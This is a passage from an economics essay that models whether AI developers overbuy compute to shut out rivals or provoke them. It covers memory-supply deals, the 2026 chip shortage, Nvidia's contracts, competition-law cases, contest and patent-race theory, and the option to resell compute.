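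Customers sometimes gain from overbuying. With 14 units available, the price is 16, compared with 16.5 if supply were unlimited, because A has bought more than the two firms together would have sold and has no better use for it than to sell it. Avenel and Christin conclude that the effect on welfare is ambiguous, although overbuying in their model always shuts the newcomer out completely.

This result depends mostly on the order of the offers. B can't raise its bid before A has signed, and the supplier never plays one buyer off against the other. Avenel and Christin chose this order because the model often has no equilibrium when both firms make offers at once. A real supplier with two eager customers would be reluctant to promise everything to the first at cost.

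### What could let one firm outbid the other

Signing a contract earlier makes A the first buyer. This helps most if A signs before B realises that supply will be short, because the supplier then has no competing offer. A developer that correctly forecasts a shortage can get the scarce input at the old price without intending to deprive anyone.

Cheaper capital also helps. Suppose A and B must pay for chips a year before they earn anything from them, and A can borrow at 10% while B pays 25%. The 18 at stake between them is then worth 16.4 to A today and 14.4 to B. A wins the 3 disputed units even though B would use them just as productively.

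Third, A might gain by leaving some of the input unused. In the 12-unit case, A's gain equalled B's loss because every unit was used. A single owner of all 12 might prefer to use fewer and charge more. *Competition for Scarce Resources* (Eső, Nocke and White, 2010) covers a fixed amount of capacity that is divided among firms to maximize the industry's total profit. According to Avenel and Christin, one firm gets all of it if unit costs are constant, and leaves part of it idle if there is a great deal of capacity.

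Whether leaving units idle is profitable depends on how much the owner saves by doing so. Let *w* again be the part of the 12 that A pays only when it uses a unit. If A owned the whole supply, it would want to use 15 − *w*/2 units, so it would leave some of its 12 units idle only if *w* were more than 6. The earlier estimate of *w* for chips was about 1.7, so the owner of a large fleet would run all of it and has no advantage of this kind over a rival in an auction.

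The answer is different for a component such as memory, because its owner still has to pay for the rest of the chip, the building and the power. If memory made up a quarter of the unit cost, *w* would be 9 and a sole owner would use 10.5 of the 12 units. It would earn a profit of 74.25, while the two firms could earn 72 between them by using all 12. The sole owner could therefore afford to outbid its rival by at most 2.25.

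This depends on suppliers being slow to expand. If the supplier in the example could raise its capacity from 12 units to more than 15.4, an increase of 28%, A would no longer find it worthwhile to buy everything. A's own order could prompt part of that expansion. A developer that tries to buy up the supply of memory gives memory makers a reason to build factories, so it can expect to leave its rivals short only for as long as a factory takes to build.

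### OpenAI's agreements with the memory makers

The best-known possible case of overbuying in AI dates from October 2025, when OpenAI announced that Samsung and SK Hynix, the two largest makers of memory chips, were joining its Stargate data-centre programme. OpenAI wrote that the two companies planned to expand production, with a target of 900,000 wafers a month (wafers are the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips). Press estimates put that at around 40% of world output of DRAM, the main type of working memory.

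Samsung and SK signed letters of intent, which record what the parties expect to do and generally leave the purchase to a later contract. Samsung presented 900,000 wafers a month as the level that OpenAI's demand might reach. An order of that size would have left every other buyer with far less, but the announcements gave no price and named no penalty if OpenAI bought less.

A letter like this doesn't give OpenAI any memory, so it can't leave a rival short the way A's 9 units do. It might still raise prices if other buyers rush to secure supplies before OpenAI takes them. Memory prices jumped at the start of 2026, a few months after the letter, but many companies were buying memory for AI at the time. Without a fixed price of its own, OpenAI would have faced the same increase as everyone else, as in the case where A's profit falls from 36 to 25.

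The companies said the agreements were meant to meet OpenAI's own needs, and nothing in their announcements points to a plan to deprive competitors. OpenAI signed with both manufacturers on the same day, which fits such a plan but fits a very large need just as well. The request that the manufacturers expand production counts against such a plan, because a buyer trying to leave rivals short wants supply to stay fixed.

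### The scramble of October 2026

A year later, the shortage itself was not in doubt. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that companies were fighting over compute internally as well as with each other. Google had paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had moved some of its computing allocation to another project, and shortly afterwards he left for OpenAI. San Francisco Compute, which rents out other firms' data centres, was sending its chief technology officer around the world to look for capacity that others had missed.

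The clearest report of one developer refusing to supply another concerns Meta. *The State of AI in Silicon Valley*, by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2026), says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Meta for computing power and was refused. Anthropic got it from SpaceX instead, under a deal signed in May for more than 300 megawatts of capacity and about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Meta's reasons aren't known, and it may have needed the chips itself. Its refusal didn't stop Anthropic from getting computing power, because SpaceX found it more profitable to rent chips to a competitor than to leave them idle.

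This is a general problem for the view that stockpiles leave rivals short. In the two-firm example, B can't get the input elsewhere once A holds it. If several firms own the input, all of them must refuse to supply B, and each has a reason to leave that to the others. SpaceX, as the owner of xAI, had as much reason as anyone to withhold, but QbitAI reports that its AI revenue reached $2.56 billion in one quarter, more than triple the figure a year earlier.

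Smaller companies had a harder time. QbitAI describes cloud providers that used to rent out chips by the hour but began asking startups for multi-year contracts as the leading developers locked up capacity. Some wanted up to 30% of the contract's value in advance or a guarantor. These terms favour whoever can raise money cheaply, as in the example with different interest rates. In September, The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* described a wave of startups raising money because of the infrastructure shortage, including the maker of an AI assistant called Instinct, which was in talks for $1 billion.

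Large purchases did leave some firms short, but that doesn't make the purchases strategic. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* attributes Anthropic's buying to unexpected demand for its coding and office products. Hsiao (2026), in *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips*, sees a hedging strategy, and cites a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra Holdings, then only seven months old. A developer worried about running out might sign with any supplier, even one that new, whereas a developer trying to corner the market would hardly need to.

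Avenel and Christin suggest a way to tell the motives apart. They think a firm that buys very large quantities at a high price is probably expecting high demand, because buying the whole supply to exclude a rival soon becomes too expensive. In the running example, A would buy out a supply of up to 15.4 units at a unit cost of 12, but only up to 12.8 units at a unit cost of 15. QbitAI cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that the rent for an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By this test, developers that kept signing contracts as rents rose were buying for use. The shortage may also have been brief, since Parekh reported falling rents by the end of November.

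### Nvidia's contracts and its unsold chips

Nvidia, which buys components from many of the same suppliers as its competitors, fits the model better than any AI developer does. Its commitments for memory alone had reached $160 billion by August 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*). By November, its total commitments to suppliers and customers were $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told investors that the supply agreements run to the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

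These contracts could leave other chip designers short of memory or packaging capacity. Nvidia's head of operations, Debora Shoquist, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage" when the company announced further agreements on November 17. Under one of them, the Taiwanese company Kinsus, which makes substrates, the base layers on which chips are mounted, plans to expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current level. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, with the additional capacity due in the third quarter of 2028.

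The Kinsus agreement reserves capacity for Nvidia, but that capacity is new, so Nvidia's competitors lose nothing they had before. They may, however, find it harder to get Kinsus to build anything for them. The dates also suggest that a shortage of such parts can last close to two years from the decision to expand.

In the same month, however, other reports suggested that Nvidia had bought more than it could easily sell. Tangermann (2026), in *Jensen Huang Was Allegedly Making Graphics Cards Hard to Obtain on Purpose*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company faced an "avalanche" of wafers and memory just as its chips were becoming unaffordable even for major cloud providers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded by financing smaller cloud companies and data-centre developers that would buy the chips. Captn Jank (2026), in *NVIDIA Allegedly Engineered Scarcity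 By Funding AI Startups To Buy Its GPUs*, adds from the same report that Kress argued against this at a meeting in August, partly because she worried that the small cloud companies couldn't afford the chips.

Both articles raise the possibility that Nvidia was creating artificial scarcity by holding prices up when it could have lowered them to sell its growing supply. Tangermann presents this as speculation. He also mentions a claim by the AI critic Ed Zitron that about half of the chips Nvidia has sold are in warehouses. If that were true, it would be the largest case of warehousing on record, but chips can also be in storage because the data centre that needs them isn't finished.

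Even on the least favourable reading, Nvidia was lending money to create more buyers, whereas overbuying reduces the number of firms that can get an input. The Information's *Nscale, Firmus Deals Hinge on Nvidia Extending Investment Sprint* attributes the company's investments in startups and small clouds to Huang's focus on keeping demand for its chips strong. Such a seller has good reason to stop any one developer from taking the whole supply, because a developer without rivals would not have to compete with other buyers for chips.

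It was uncertain how long this could go on. Dina (2026) reported in *‘I don't even need you guys’* that Nvidia's financing had supported a record 129 venture deals, but that Huang had already begun to pull back and Kress was likely to go further. In August, several Wall Street firms had pledged to raise $500 billion to help customers buy Nvidia's chips. Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in the Journal article *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* that the firms had not provided any of it by mid-November. If that money doesn't arrive, smaller developers could run short of chips while Nvidia has chips to sell.

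### Stock as leverage over the supplier

A buyer can also hold stock to influence the firm that sells to it. *Strategic Inventories in Vertical Contracts* (Anand, Anupindi and Bassok, 2008) models one supplier and one buyer over two periods, with the supplier setting a new price in each. A buyer that enters the second period with stock needs less from the supplier, so the supplier has to offer a lower price to sell it anything more.

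In the running example, suppose A is the only firm in the market, the supplier's cost is 12 per unit and storage is free. Without storage, the supplier charges 21 in both periods and A sells 4.5 units each time. If A can store, it buys 2.65 extra units in the first period.

| | Price in period 1 | Price in period 2 | A earns in total | Supplier earns in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot store | 21 | 21 | 40.5 | 81 |
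| A can store | 21.53 | 18.35 | 43.4 | 85.8 |

The supplier expects A to stock up, so it charges slightly more at first. Both firms still gain, because the lower price in the second period lets them sell more in total. A's gain doesn't come from hurting a competitor. If A had a competitor and the supplier charged all its customers the same price, A's stock would make the input cheaper for the competitor too.

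The leverage disappears when the supplier has other customers waiting, as Nvidia did for most of 2026. If a developer with spare chips had put off its next order, Nvidia would have sold the new chips to someone else. Stock gives a buyer more leverage when the supplier has too much to sell, and the reported surge in wafer and memory supply suggests that Nvidia came closer to that position during the year. Large cloud companies were also designing their own chips, which gives a buyer similar leverage without a stockpile that loses value.

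### What competition law requires

Accusations of overbuying are old and have rarely succeeded. In the 1945 case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, the US government argued that the company had bought up deposits of bauxite, the ore from which aluminium is made, "in excess of its needs" so that nobody else could have them. The argument persuaded neither the trial judge nor the appeal court. Judge Learned Hand thought the issue was whether Alcoa had really supposed the deposits would be useful, which depended on how far the court believed Alcoa's witnesses.

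A European case is closer to the chip shortage. In its 2003 decision on Wanadoo, an internet provider owned by France Télécom, the European Commission found that the two companies' orders had taken up almost all the capacity of Alcatel, then the only approved supplier of broadband modems. A competitor, T-Online, had obtained only a tenth as many modems as Wanadoo had in stock. France Télécom also controlled which modems could be used on its network, and it had delayed approval of another manufacturer's. The Commission treated these facts as background and attached no direct legal consequence to them. Avenel and Christin point out that it isn't clear whether Wanadoo was trying to deprive competitors or to secure its own supply.

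The US Supreme Court set the main legal test in *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007). Ross-Simmons, a sawmill in Washington state, accused its larger competitor Weyerhaeuser of driving it out of business by paying too much for alder logs and buying more than it needed. A jury agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the verdict. It held that a claim of predatory bidding requires proof of two things:

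1. The high bids raised the buyer's costs so far that it sold its own products at a loss.
2. The buyer had a dangerous probability of recovering that loss later, through its power over the price of the input.

The Court set a strict standard because firms have many legitimate reasons to bid aggressively. They may have misjudged their needs, they may expect more customers, or they may want protection against a future shortage. AI developers could give any of these reasons for buying compute.

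Under this test, A could shut B out of the market without breaking the law on predatory bidding. A buys all 12 units for 12 each and sells the output for 18, so it makes no loss, and it would still break even if bidding raised the input price to 18. The test fits a buyer that wants cheap logs once its competitors have gone, whereas a developer that overbuys wants a stronger position in the market for AI services. The Court noted that a buyer might also recover its losses by charging customers more, but it didn't think that was happening in the case before it. Avenel and Christin would have courts weigh the harm and benefit of each case of overbuying, since overbuying can lower prices as well as raise them.

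An OECD review of the market for AI compute reports that competition authorities in its member countries have so far taken limited enforcement action, although some investigations are under way. The review describes a supply chain with few firms at each level and demand that often exceeds supply, the conditions overbuying needs to leave rivals short. But the OECD singles out other conduct: bundling products to disadvantage competitors, hiring away a startup's staff instead of buying the company, and forming partnerships too small to trigger a merger review. It also wants authorities to check that partnerships between firms at different levels of the supply chain, such as a chip maker and a developer, don't cut off rivals.

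## The view that a stockpile makes rivals build more

In both previous arguments, B ends up smaller, either because it chooses to sell less or because it can't get the input. Other writers expect a large stock to provoke rivals into building more. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, argues in *The Game Theory of AI CapEx* that whenever Microsoft spends more on data centres, its cloud rival Amazon has a reason to do the same, and that each increase makes the next one easier to justify.

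Sequoia Capital's view is an investor's opinion based on a thought experiment rather than data. It imagines a company that is certain AI will matter as much as the internet and has no competitors. Such a company would wait for revenue and for better data-centre designs, so Sequoia concludes that competition explains much of the hurry to build. It also suggests that the large cloud companies may be overbuilding as a defence, because only firms that can survive big write-offs can afford to take part. Sequoia therefore expects these companies to provoke one another into building more while smaller firms struggle to keep up. Sequoia has an interest in the outcome because it funds startups, and it describes the building boom as effectively a subsidy for them.

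In the running example, B gains less from an extra unit the more A sells. For B to build more in reply, its gain from building has to rise with A's stock. That can happen if the firms are competing for a prize that mostly goes to whoever is ahead. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the extreme position that the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work, will dominate and the second will get almost nothing. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, assumes a milder advantage: the first developer to release a model gets the larger share of the market, because customers find it costly to switch and other companies build products on it.

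### A contest for a prize of 100

Economists model this kind of rivalry as a contest. Suppose A and B compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their total effort. Effort might be spending on computing power to train models, and neither firm gets it back if it loses. If A's effort is *x* and B's is *y*, A's expected profit is

100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of effort adds 100*y*/(*x* + *y*)² to A's expected winnings and costs 1. A should keep adding effort until the two are equal, so its best response is

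*x* = √(100*y*) − *y*.

| B's effort | A's best response |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16 |
| 16 | 24 |
| 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 24 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 100 | 0 |

A's best response rises until B's effort reaches 25 and then falls. If B is hardly trying, A can get a good chance of winning by spending little. As B does more, A has to do more to protect that chance. Beyond 25, an extra unit of A's effort improves its odds too little to be worth the money.

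Sequoia's account of escalation fits the first half of the table. If B starts at 4, A responds with 16, B raises its effort to 24, and A goes to 24.99. They settle at 25 each, and each has an even chance of winning and an expected profit of 25. Together they spend half the prize on effort, whereas a firm without a rival could have won with almost none. But the escalation stops there, and it happened only because B started far below 25.

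Both firms can also spend more without either reacting to the other. If A and B both come to believe that the prize is worth 200, each will commit 50, which an outsider could mistake for escalation.

Suppose A can commit to an effort *x* first and B sees it. B's best response makes their total effort 10√*x*, so A's expected profit becomes 10√*x* − *x*. This is highest at *x* = 25, which A would have chosen anyway. If A commits to 49 instead, B cuts its effort to 21, but A's profit also falls to 21. When the two rivals are equal, committing first does not raise A's profit, whereas in the quantity market it raised A's profit from 36 to 40.5.

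This is because B's best response is flat at 25, so a small change in A's effort has no effect on B's. Dixit (1987) noted this for small changes in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*. Possajennikov (2008) proved in *Commitment in Symmetric Contests* that larger commitments don't help either, as long as each extra unit of effort improves a firm's odds by no more than the one before.

That condition matters for AI. Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each firm's odds depend on its effort raised to the power 1.5, so that doubling its effort makes its odds 2.8 times as good. If both choose at once, each commits 37.5 and expects to earn 12.5. But if one firm moves first and commits 53, its rival can't expect to profit from any level of effort, so the rival drops out and the first mover earns 47. Possajennikov cites earlier work by Baye and Shin showing that commitment is profitable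 in such contests when the power is between about 1.41 and 2. An early stock of compute could therefore pre-empt an equal rival if a somewhat larger training run made a developer much more likely to win, but not if returns diminish.

The number of contestants also matters. When three equal firms choose at once under the original rule, each commits 22.2 and earns 11.1. If one firm can commit first, its best choice is 37.5. The other two then cut back to 18.75 each, and the first mover earns 12.5. It gains because each of the other firms faces two rivals who together commit more than it does, and so responds to extra effort by committing less. Dixit found that, with many players, a first mover will commit more than it would if everyone chose at once, as long as no rival has a better than even chance of winning. If several leading AI developers are of similar strength, the contest model predicts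 that a large early stock makes the others build slightly less.

### When one developer is already ahead

Suppose A's effort is twice as effective as B's, perhaps because it has better researchers or training methods. A's chance of winning is now 2*x*/(2*x* + *y*), and the order of moves matters.

| Who commits first | A's effort | B's effort | A's chance of winning | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
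| Neither | 22.2 | 22.2 | 67% | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| A | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| B | 18.75 | 12.5 | 75% | 56.25 | 12.5 |

If A moves first, it commits 50. B would then have to spend more than its chance of winning is worth, so it drops out, and A earns 50 instead of 44.4. Dixit found that, in general, a favourite that moves first commits more than it would if both moved at the same time, and an underdog that moves first commits less.

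Pre-emption in this kind of contest therefore favours a developer that already has a substantial lead. If A's effort were only 1.2 times as effective as B's, moving first would raise A's profit from 29.75 to 30, and B would stay in the contest. If it were 1.5 times as effective, moving first would raise A's profit by 1.5.

The last row of the table complicates this conclusion, because A earns most when B goes first. B commits only 12.5, knowing that A will respond with restraint, and both firms save money. Baik and Shogren (2008), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, a reprinted comment on Dixit's article, questioned whether the favourite would move first. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, explain that both sides prefer the underdog to lead. If the firms can choose when to move, the underdog leads. *More on more efficient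 rent seeking and strategic behavior in contests* (1994) summarises Wolfgang Leininger's proof of the same result, in which total spending is also lower than when both move together. In this example, it falls from 44.4 to 31.25.

This peaceful outcome is unlikely with compute, because B can't commit to a small effort. Once A has settled on 18.75, B would like to raise its effort from 12.5 to 23.7, and nothing stops it from buying more chips. Romano and Yildirim's donors have the same problem, since they can't commit to a small gift. A can commit to its 50 units if the money is sunk. A stock that its owner can add to but not reduce therefore suits the favourite's strategy of moving first and committing heavily. *Favorites and Underdogs* (Shogren and Baik, 1992) found that favourites who moved first in a laboratory contest did commit more than they otherwise would have, and that the contestants'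 combined spending used up more of the prize's value.

The contest thus predicts that a leader will build more if the laggard stockpiles, but that a laggard will build less if the leader does. When B, the laggard, raises its effort from 12.5 to 22.2, A's best response rises from 18.75 to 22.2. When A raises its effort above 22.2, B's best response falls. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer would call effort a strategic complement for the leader and a strategic substitute for the laggard.

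### Races, discouragement and leapfrogging

A contest happens all at once, but AI development takes years, and each developer can see at least some of the others' progress. Economists studied this situation in the 1980s as a patent race, in which firms pay for research until one of them makes a discovery. They found that even a very small lead can make a rival give up.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models two firms racing to make the same discovery. A firm's chance of success at any moment rises with the total time it has spent on research. The race is profitable for one firm alone, but not if both stay until the end. If one firm has a head start, however small, the other drops out immediately.

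The argument works backwards from a later stage of the race. Research loses money at first and becomes worthwhile only after a firm has enough experience. The early starter reaches that point first and will never quit after that. The latecomer would still be expecting a loss, so it would have to quit. It can foresee this, so it never starts, even though it might have had an almost even chance of making the discovery if both firms had carried on.

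This result disappears if the laggard can jump ahead, which Fudenberg and colleagues call leapfrogging. Suppose the firms have to make a preliminary discovery before they can work on the final one. The firm with less experience may make the preliminary discovery first by luck and become the favourite. That possibility can keep it in the race, at least for a while. A chance of winning is not enough to keep the laggard in; it also needs some hope of taking the lead.

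Leapfrogging is also possible if firms learn about each other's progress late. In another of the paper's models, each firm chooses in each period whether to do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost. It knows only what its rival had done by the end of the previous period. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8 and two cost 20. A needs one more step to finish and B needs two. If A takes one step, B can take two and tie, which gives each an even chance of the prize. A can prevent this by taking two steps, but would rather save money by taking one if B gives up. Because each firm could exploit a predictable rival, both randomize. A takes two steps 60% of the time, and B does so 24% of the time. If B is two or more steps behind, it quits at once, and A continues one step at a time.

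Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner, if at all, only in the first stage. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that whether a lead is decisive depends on each firm's distance from the finish, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it does research. A stock of compute could make a firm's research more efficient or shorten the distance it has left to cover.

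When progress is uncertain, laggards tend to slow down rather than quit. In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) found that the leader works harder than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached a similar result for a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up.

A stockpile should therefore calm a race if it opens a gap between rivals and intensify the race if it closes one. Developers seem to respond when a rival draws level. Qi describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" in December 2025 and moved resources away from planned products after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. However, he was responding to a released model, not to a stock of chips.

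AI developers also run one race after another, since each generation of models gives laggards a new chance. Vickers analysed a series of races in which the winner of each starts the next with an advantage. One firm tends to become increasingly dominant if competition between the firms' products is intense, but the firms tend to take turns in the lead if it is milder. By this reasoning, an early stockpile is more likely to bring a lasting advantage when AI developers are competing hard on price, because the laggard earns little from second place.

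### What the models of AI races let developers choose

Several papers from 2026 apply this kind of theory to AI. Their results are often quoted as evidence that developers must race, but none of their models includes a developer's choice of how much compute to hold. How far the results apply to stockpiles depends on which choices the models do include.

In Tan's model, two players each decide when to deploy AGI. Deployment has a fixed cost, and there is some chance that the system is unsafe and causes a disaster that harms both players equally. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, a disaster would cost each player 100, and the player that doesn't deploy gets nothing. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only if a safe AGI is worth more than 37.5. But a player would rather be first than second whenever a safe AGI is worth more than 12.5. Between those values,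 both players race to deploy even though they expect to lose from it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Making the disaster ten times worse raises the first figure to 262.5 but leaves the second at 12.5. A disaster costs the leader and the follower the same, so its size doesn't affect which of them a player would rather be. A player might race even sooner if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, that difference alone is worth 10 to it when a disaster costs 100, which is enough to cover the whole cost of deployment.

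The cancellation relies on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan also assumes that safety improves with time, so if a player's restraint delayed deployment, a disaster would become less likely, and the harm it would do would matter again. The other crucial assumption is that the winner takes everything. If the second player got 40% of the value, both thresholds in this example would be 62.5, and the suicide region would disappear.

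In Tan's model, two players each choose a date, and neither can buy more compute to reach it sooner. But the model is relevant to capability stockpiles, because it implies that a developer wouldn't keep a finished system unreleased for long if a rival could release one too.

Qi, who calls the paper preliminary, also has developers choose a release date. A model gets better the longer its developer works on it, but the first developer to release gets more than half of the market. In Qi's simplest example, with a discount rate of 10% and fairly fast improvement, a developer without a rival would wait 2.4 years and release a model at 91% of the highest possible quality. If the first release gets 60% of the market, the earliest worthwhile release comes after about 0.7 years, at 51% of the highest possible quality.

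Qi states that both firms release at this early date, but the paper's payoffs imply that only one would. If one firm has released at 0.7 years, the other would earn 20% more by waiting until 2.4 years than by also releasing at 0.7, because it would have a better model, though a smaller share. The pressure to be first therefore speeds up only one developer's release. Compute does not affect this result, because model quality in the paper depends only on time.

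Drew Fudenberg, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, has returned to the subject with Andrew Koh in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). The new paper starts from a January 2026 panel at which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. In the model, two firms advance at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop for good. The further the leading firm goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

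The paper shows that if firms see each other stop immediately, the technology advances at least as far as a firm would take it with its rival stuck at the starting point, and no further than a firm would take it if it kept expecting its rival to stop at any moment. The gap between these limits depends on the kind of competition. In the paper's contest example, one set of values puts the limits at about 1.9 and 3.5 years of development, so rivalry could carry the technology some 80% further. In its Cournot example, where better technology lowers production costs, the limits are 0.51 and 0.59, a difference of 15%. The two examples use different assumptions about risk, so the comparison is rough.

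The paper assumes that a rival's progress never lowers the proportional gain from a firm's own progress. This holds even in a quantity market, as the running example shows for a cut in A's unit cost from 12 to 9.

| B's unit cost | A's profit at a cost of 12 | A's profit at a cost of 9 | Gain | Gain as a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 36 | 64 | 28 | 78% |
| 9 | 25 | 49 | 24 | 96% |

If B has already cut its own cost, A gains less money by cutting its cost too (24 rather than 28), but the gain is proportionally larger. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm makes progress by risking the loss of everything, so the proportional gain determines how much risk it takes, and B's progress encourages A. A firm buys a stock of chips with money, so it compares the gain in money with the bill, and B's progress discourages A. The same market can therefore encourage firms to take risks in response to a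 rival's progress while discouraging them from spending.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that choose how fast to develop and can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Both firms race when the risk is low, but they can keep to the pace of safety research when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For example, if racing would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research advances half as fast as the firms can, both would earn more by slowing down once the risk of disaster exceeded 5% a year, though they might still race.

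One version of this model comes closest to describing stockpiles. A firm's internal progress stays hidden, and earns it nothing, until it deploys the result after a fixed delay, so the firm in effect holds a small capability stockpile. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes it harder for both to hold back. A hidden stock can therefore make rivals build more, because they race when they can't be sure that there isn't one. This differs from commitment, which requires the rival to see the stock.

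*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that can either race towards superintelligence or pause. Computing power is part of the "capability gap" between them, which neither state can change. When the states are nearly level and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe, both race. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races in the hope of overtaking it.

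This laggard keeps racing, unlike the one in the patent-race models, which gives up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind also races to catch up in the equilibrium where the leader holds back. The laggard in the 1983 patent-race model quits because research costs more than it can expect to win. Fudenberg and Koh assume that development has no direct cost, and the states in Roussel and colleagues' model risk catastrophe but don't spend money on the race, so laggards in these models have little reason to quit. Stockpiling mostly involves spending money, so the patent-race models are the better guide to whether a laggard would quit.

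### AI services are also a quantity market

The main objection to the prize view is that developers also sell a service. Customers buy AI output in large amounts from several suppliers, and a developer with the second-best model can still sell access to it. As long as that is true, extra sales by one developer lower the price the others can charge, and the logic of the running example applies.

The two kinds of competition can operate together. Suppose the firms in the running example also compete for a prize of 84, and each one's chance of winning is its share of total sales. The prize might be a lasting hold on customers, which is easier to win for a firm that already has many users. With the prize, each firm sells 7 units instead of 6, and the price drops from 18 to 16. But the firms' responses to each other hardly change. An extra unit sold by A lowers B's best response by about 0.41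 units, compared with 0.5 without the prize.

A bigger prize would weaken that response further but could never reverse it between equal rivals. The contest by itself gives B no reason to react to a small change by an equal rival, so the direction of B's response depends on the quantity market. The prize explains why both developers build so much, but it doesn't make either of them respond to the other's stock by building more.

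The answer could be different if the prize depends on training rather than sales. A chip that is training a model isn't serving customers, so a developer that responds to a rival's stock by training a larger model may buy more chips and still sell less this year. This would support the view that rivals build more if we look at the developer's spending, but the view that they retreat if we look at its sales.

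The contest also assumes that a firm can't recover what it spends on effort. If a developer can use chips for training and then sell them for half of what they cost, each unit of effort has a net cost of 0.5. Two equal developers would then commit 50 each instead of 25, for the same expected profit. A high resale value thus leads both sides of a contest to build more because it makes building cheaper, whereas in the quantity market it weakens a stock as a commitment.

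## The view that compute is bought for use and can be given up

A sceptic would argue that rivals should ignore the stockpile. Developers buy compute because they expect to use it, and they sublet, sell, return or cancel what they turn out not to need. A rival can therefore infer from a large order how much demand the developer expects, but very little about what the developer will do if that forecast is wrong.

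Events in 2026 gave this view some support. SpaceX told investors in its prospectus that it could use its chips for its own models, such as Grok 5, and rent capacity to other firms (quoted in Willison 2026). Alderson considers three reasons why it rented so much to competitors: to improve its accounts before selling shares, to profit from a real shortage, and to exploit an advantage in building data centres. He thinks all three probably apply, and none involves intimidating a rival. In November, Anthropic was reportedly giving back some of its rented chips.

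However, this does not by itself establish the sceptic's conclusion, because a developer that can give up its stock only at a loss may still prefer to use it.

### Adding a resale price to the example

Suppose A has stored *k* units and can sell any of them outside the market for *r* each. A has already spent the 12 it paid for each unit, but using one now means giving up *r*. A therefore uses a unit only if doing so adds at least *r* to its revenue. When B makes its best response, 9 − *k*/2, A's last unit adds 21 − 1.5*k*. Setting this equal to *r* gives the largest stock that A will actually sell:

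*k* = (30 + 12 − 2*r*)/3.

Here 30 is the price at which customers stop buying, and 12 is B's unit cost.

| Resale value *r* | Share of cost sunk | Most A will sell | A's best stock | B sells | A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 14 | 9 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 7.5 | 37.5% | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| 9 | 25% | 8 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| 10 | 17% | 7.33 | 7.33 | 5.33 | 39.1 |
| 11 | 8% | 6.67 | 6.67 | 5.67 | 37.8 |
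| 12 | 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |

If A can resell compute for 7.5 per unit or less, the option to resell makes no difference, because A can still commit to the 9 units it wants to sell. Above 7.5, the commitment weakens gradually. Even when A can recover 10 of the 12 it paid per unit, it keeps more than two thirds of the gain from leading. The two firms return to the Cournot outcome only if A can recover the full 12.

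The reason is that A is tempted to cut back once B has settled on 4.5 units. With a full refund, A would gain 5.06 by cutting back to 6.75 units. At a resale value of 10, it would cut back to 7.75 and gain 1.56. At a resale value of 7.5, it would not cut back.

A can still buy too much. Suppose it stores 9 units when the resale value is 10. B expects A to sell 7.33 and resell the other 1.67, so B produces 5.33. A loses 2 on each unit it resells, so its profit falls to 35.8, slightly less than if it had stored nothing. If a developer holds more compute than it would use given the resale value, rivals have good reason to ignore the excess.

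### Partial commitments

Supply contracts often commit a buyer to a range. Suppose A must take at least 7 units and may take up to 10, all at 12 each. If B expects A to sell 7, B sells 5.5. A would then like to sell only 6.25 but has to take the minimum of 7. B can ignore the option on the other 3 units, and A earns 38.5.

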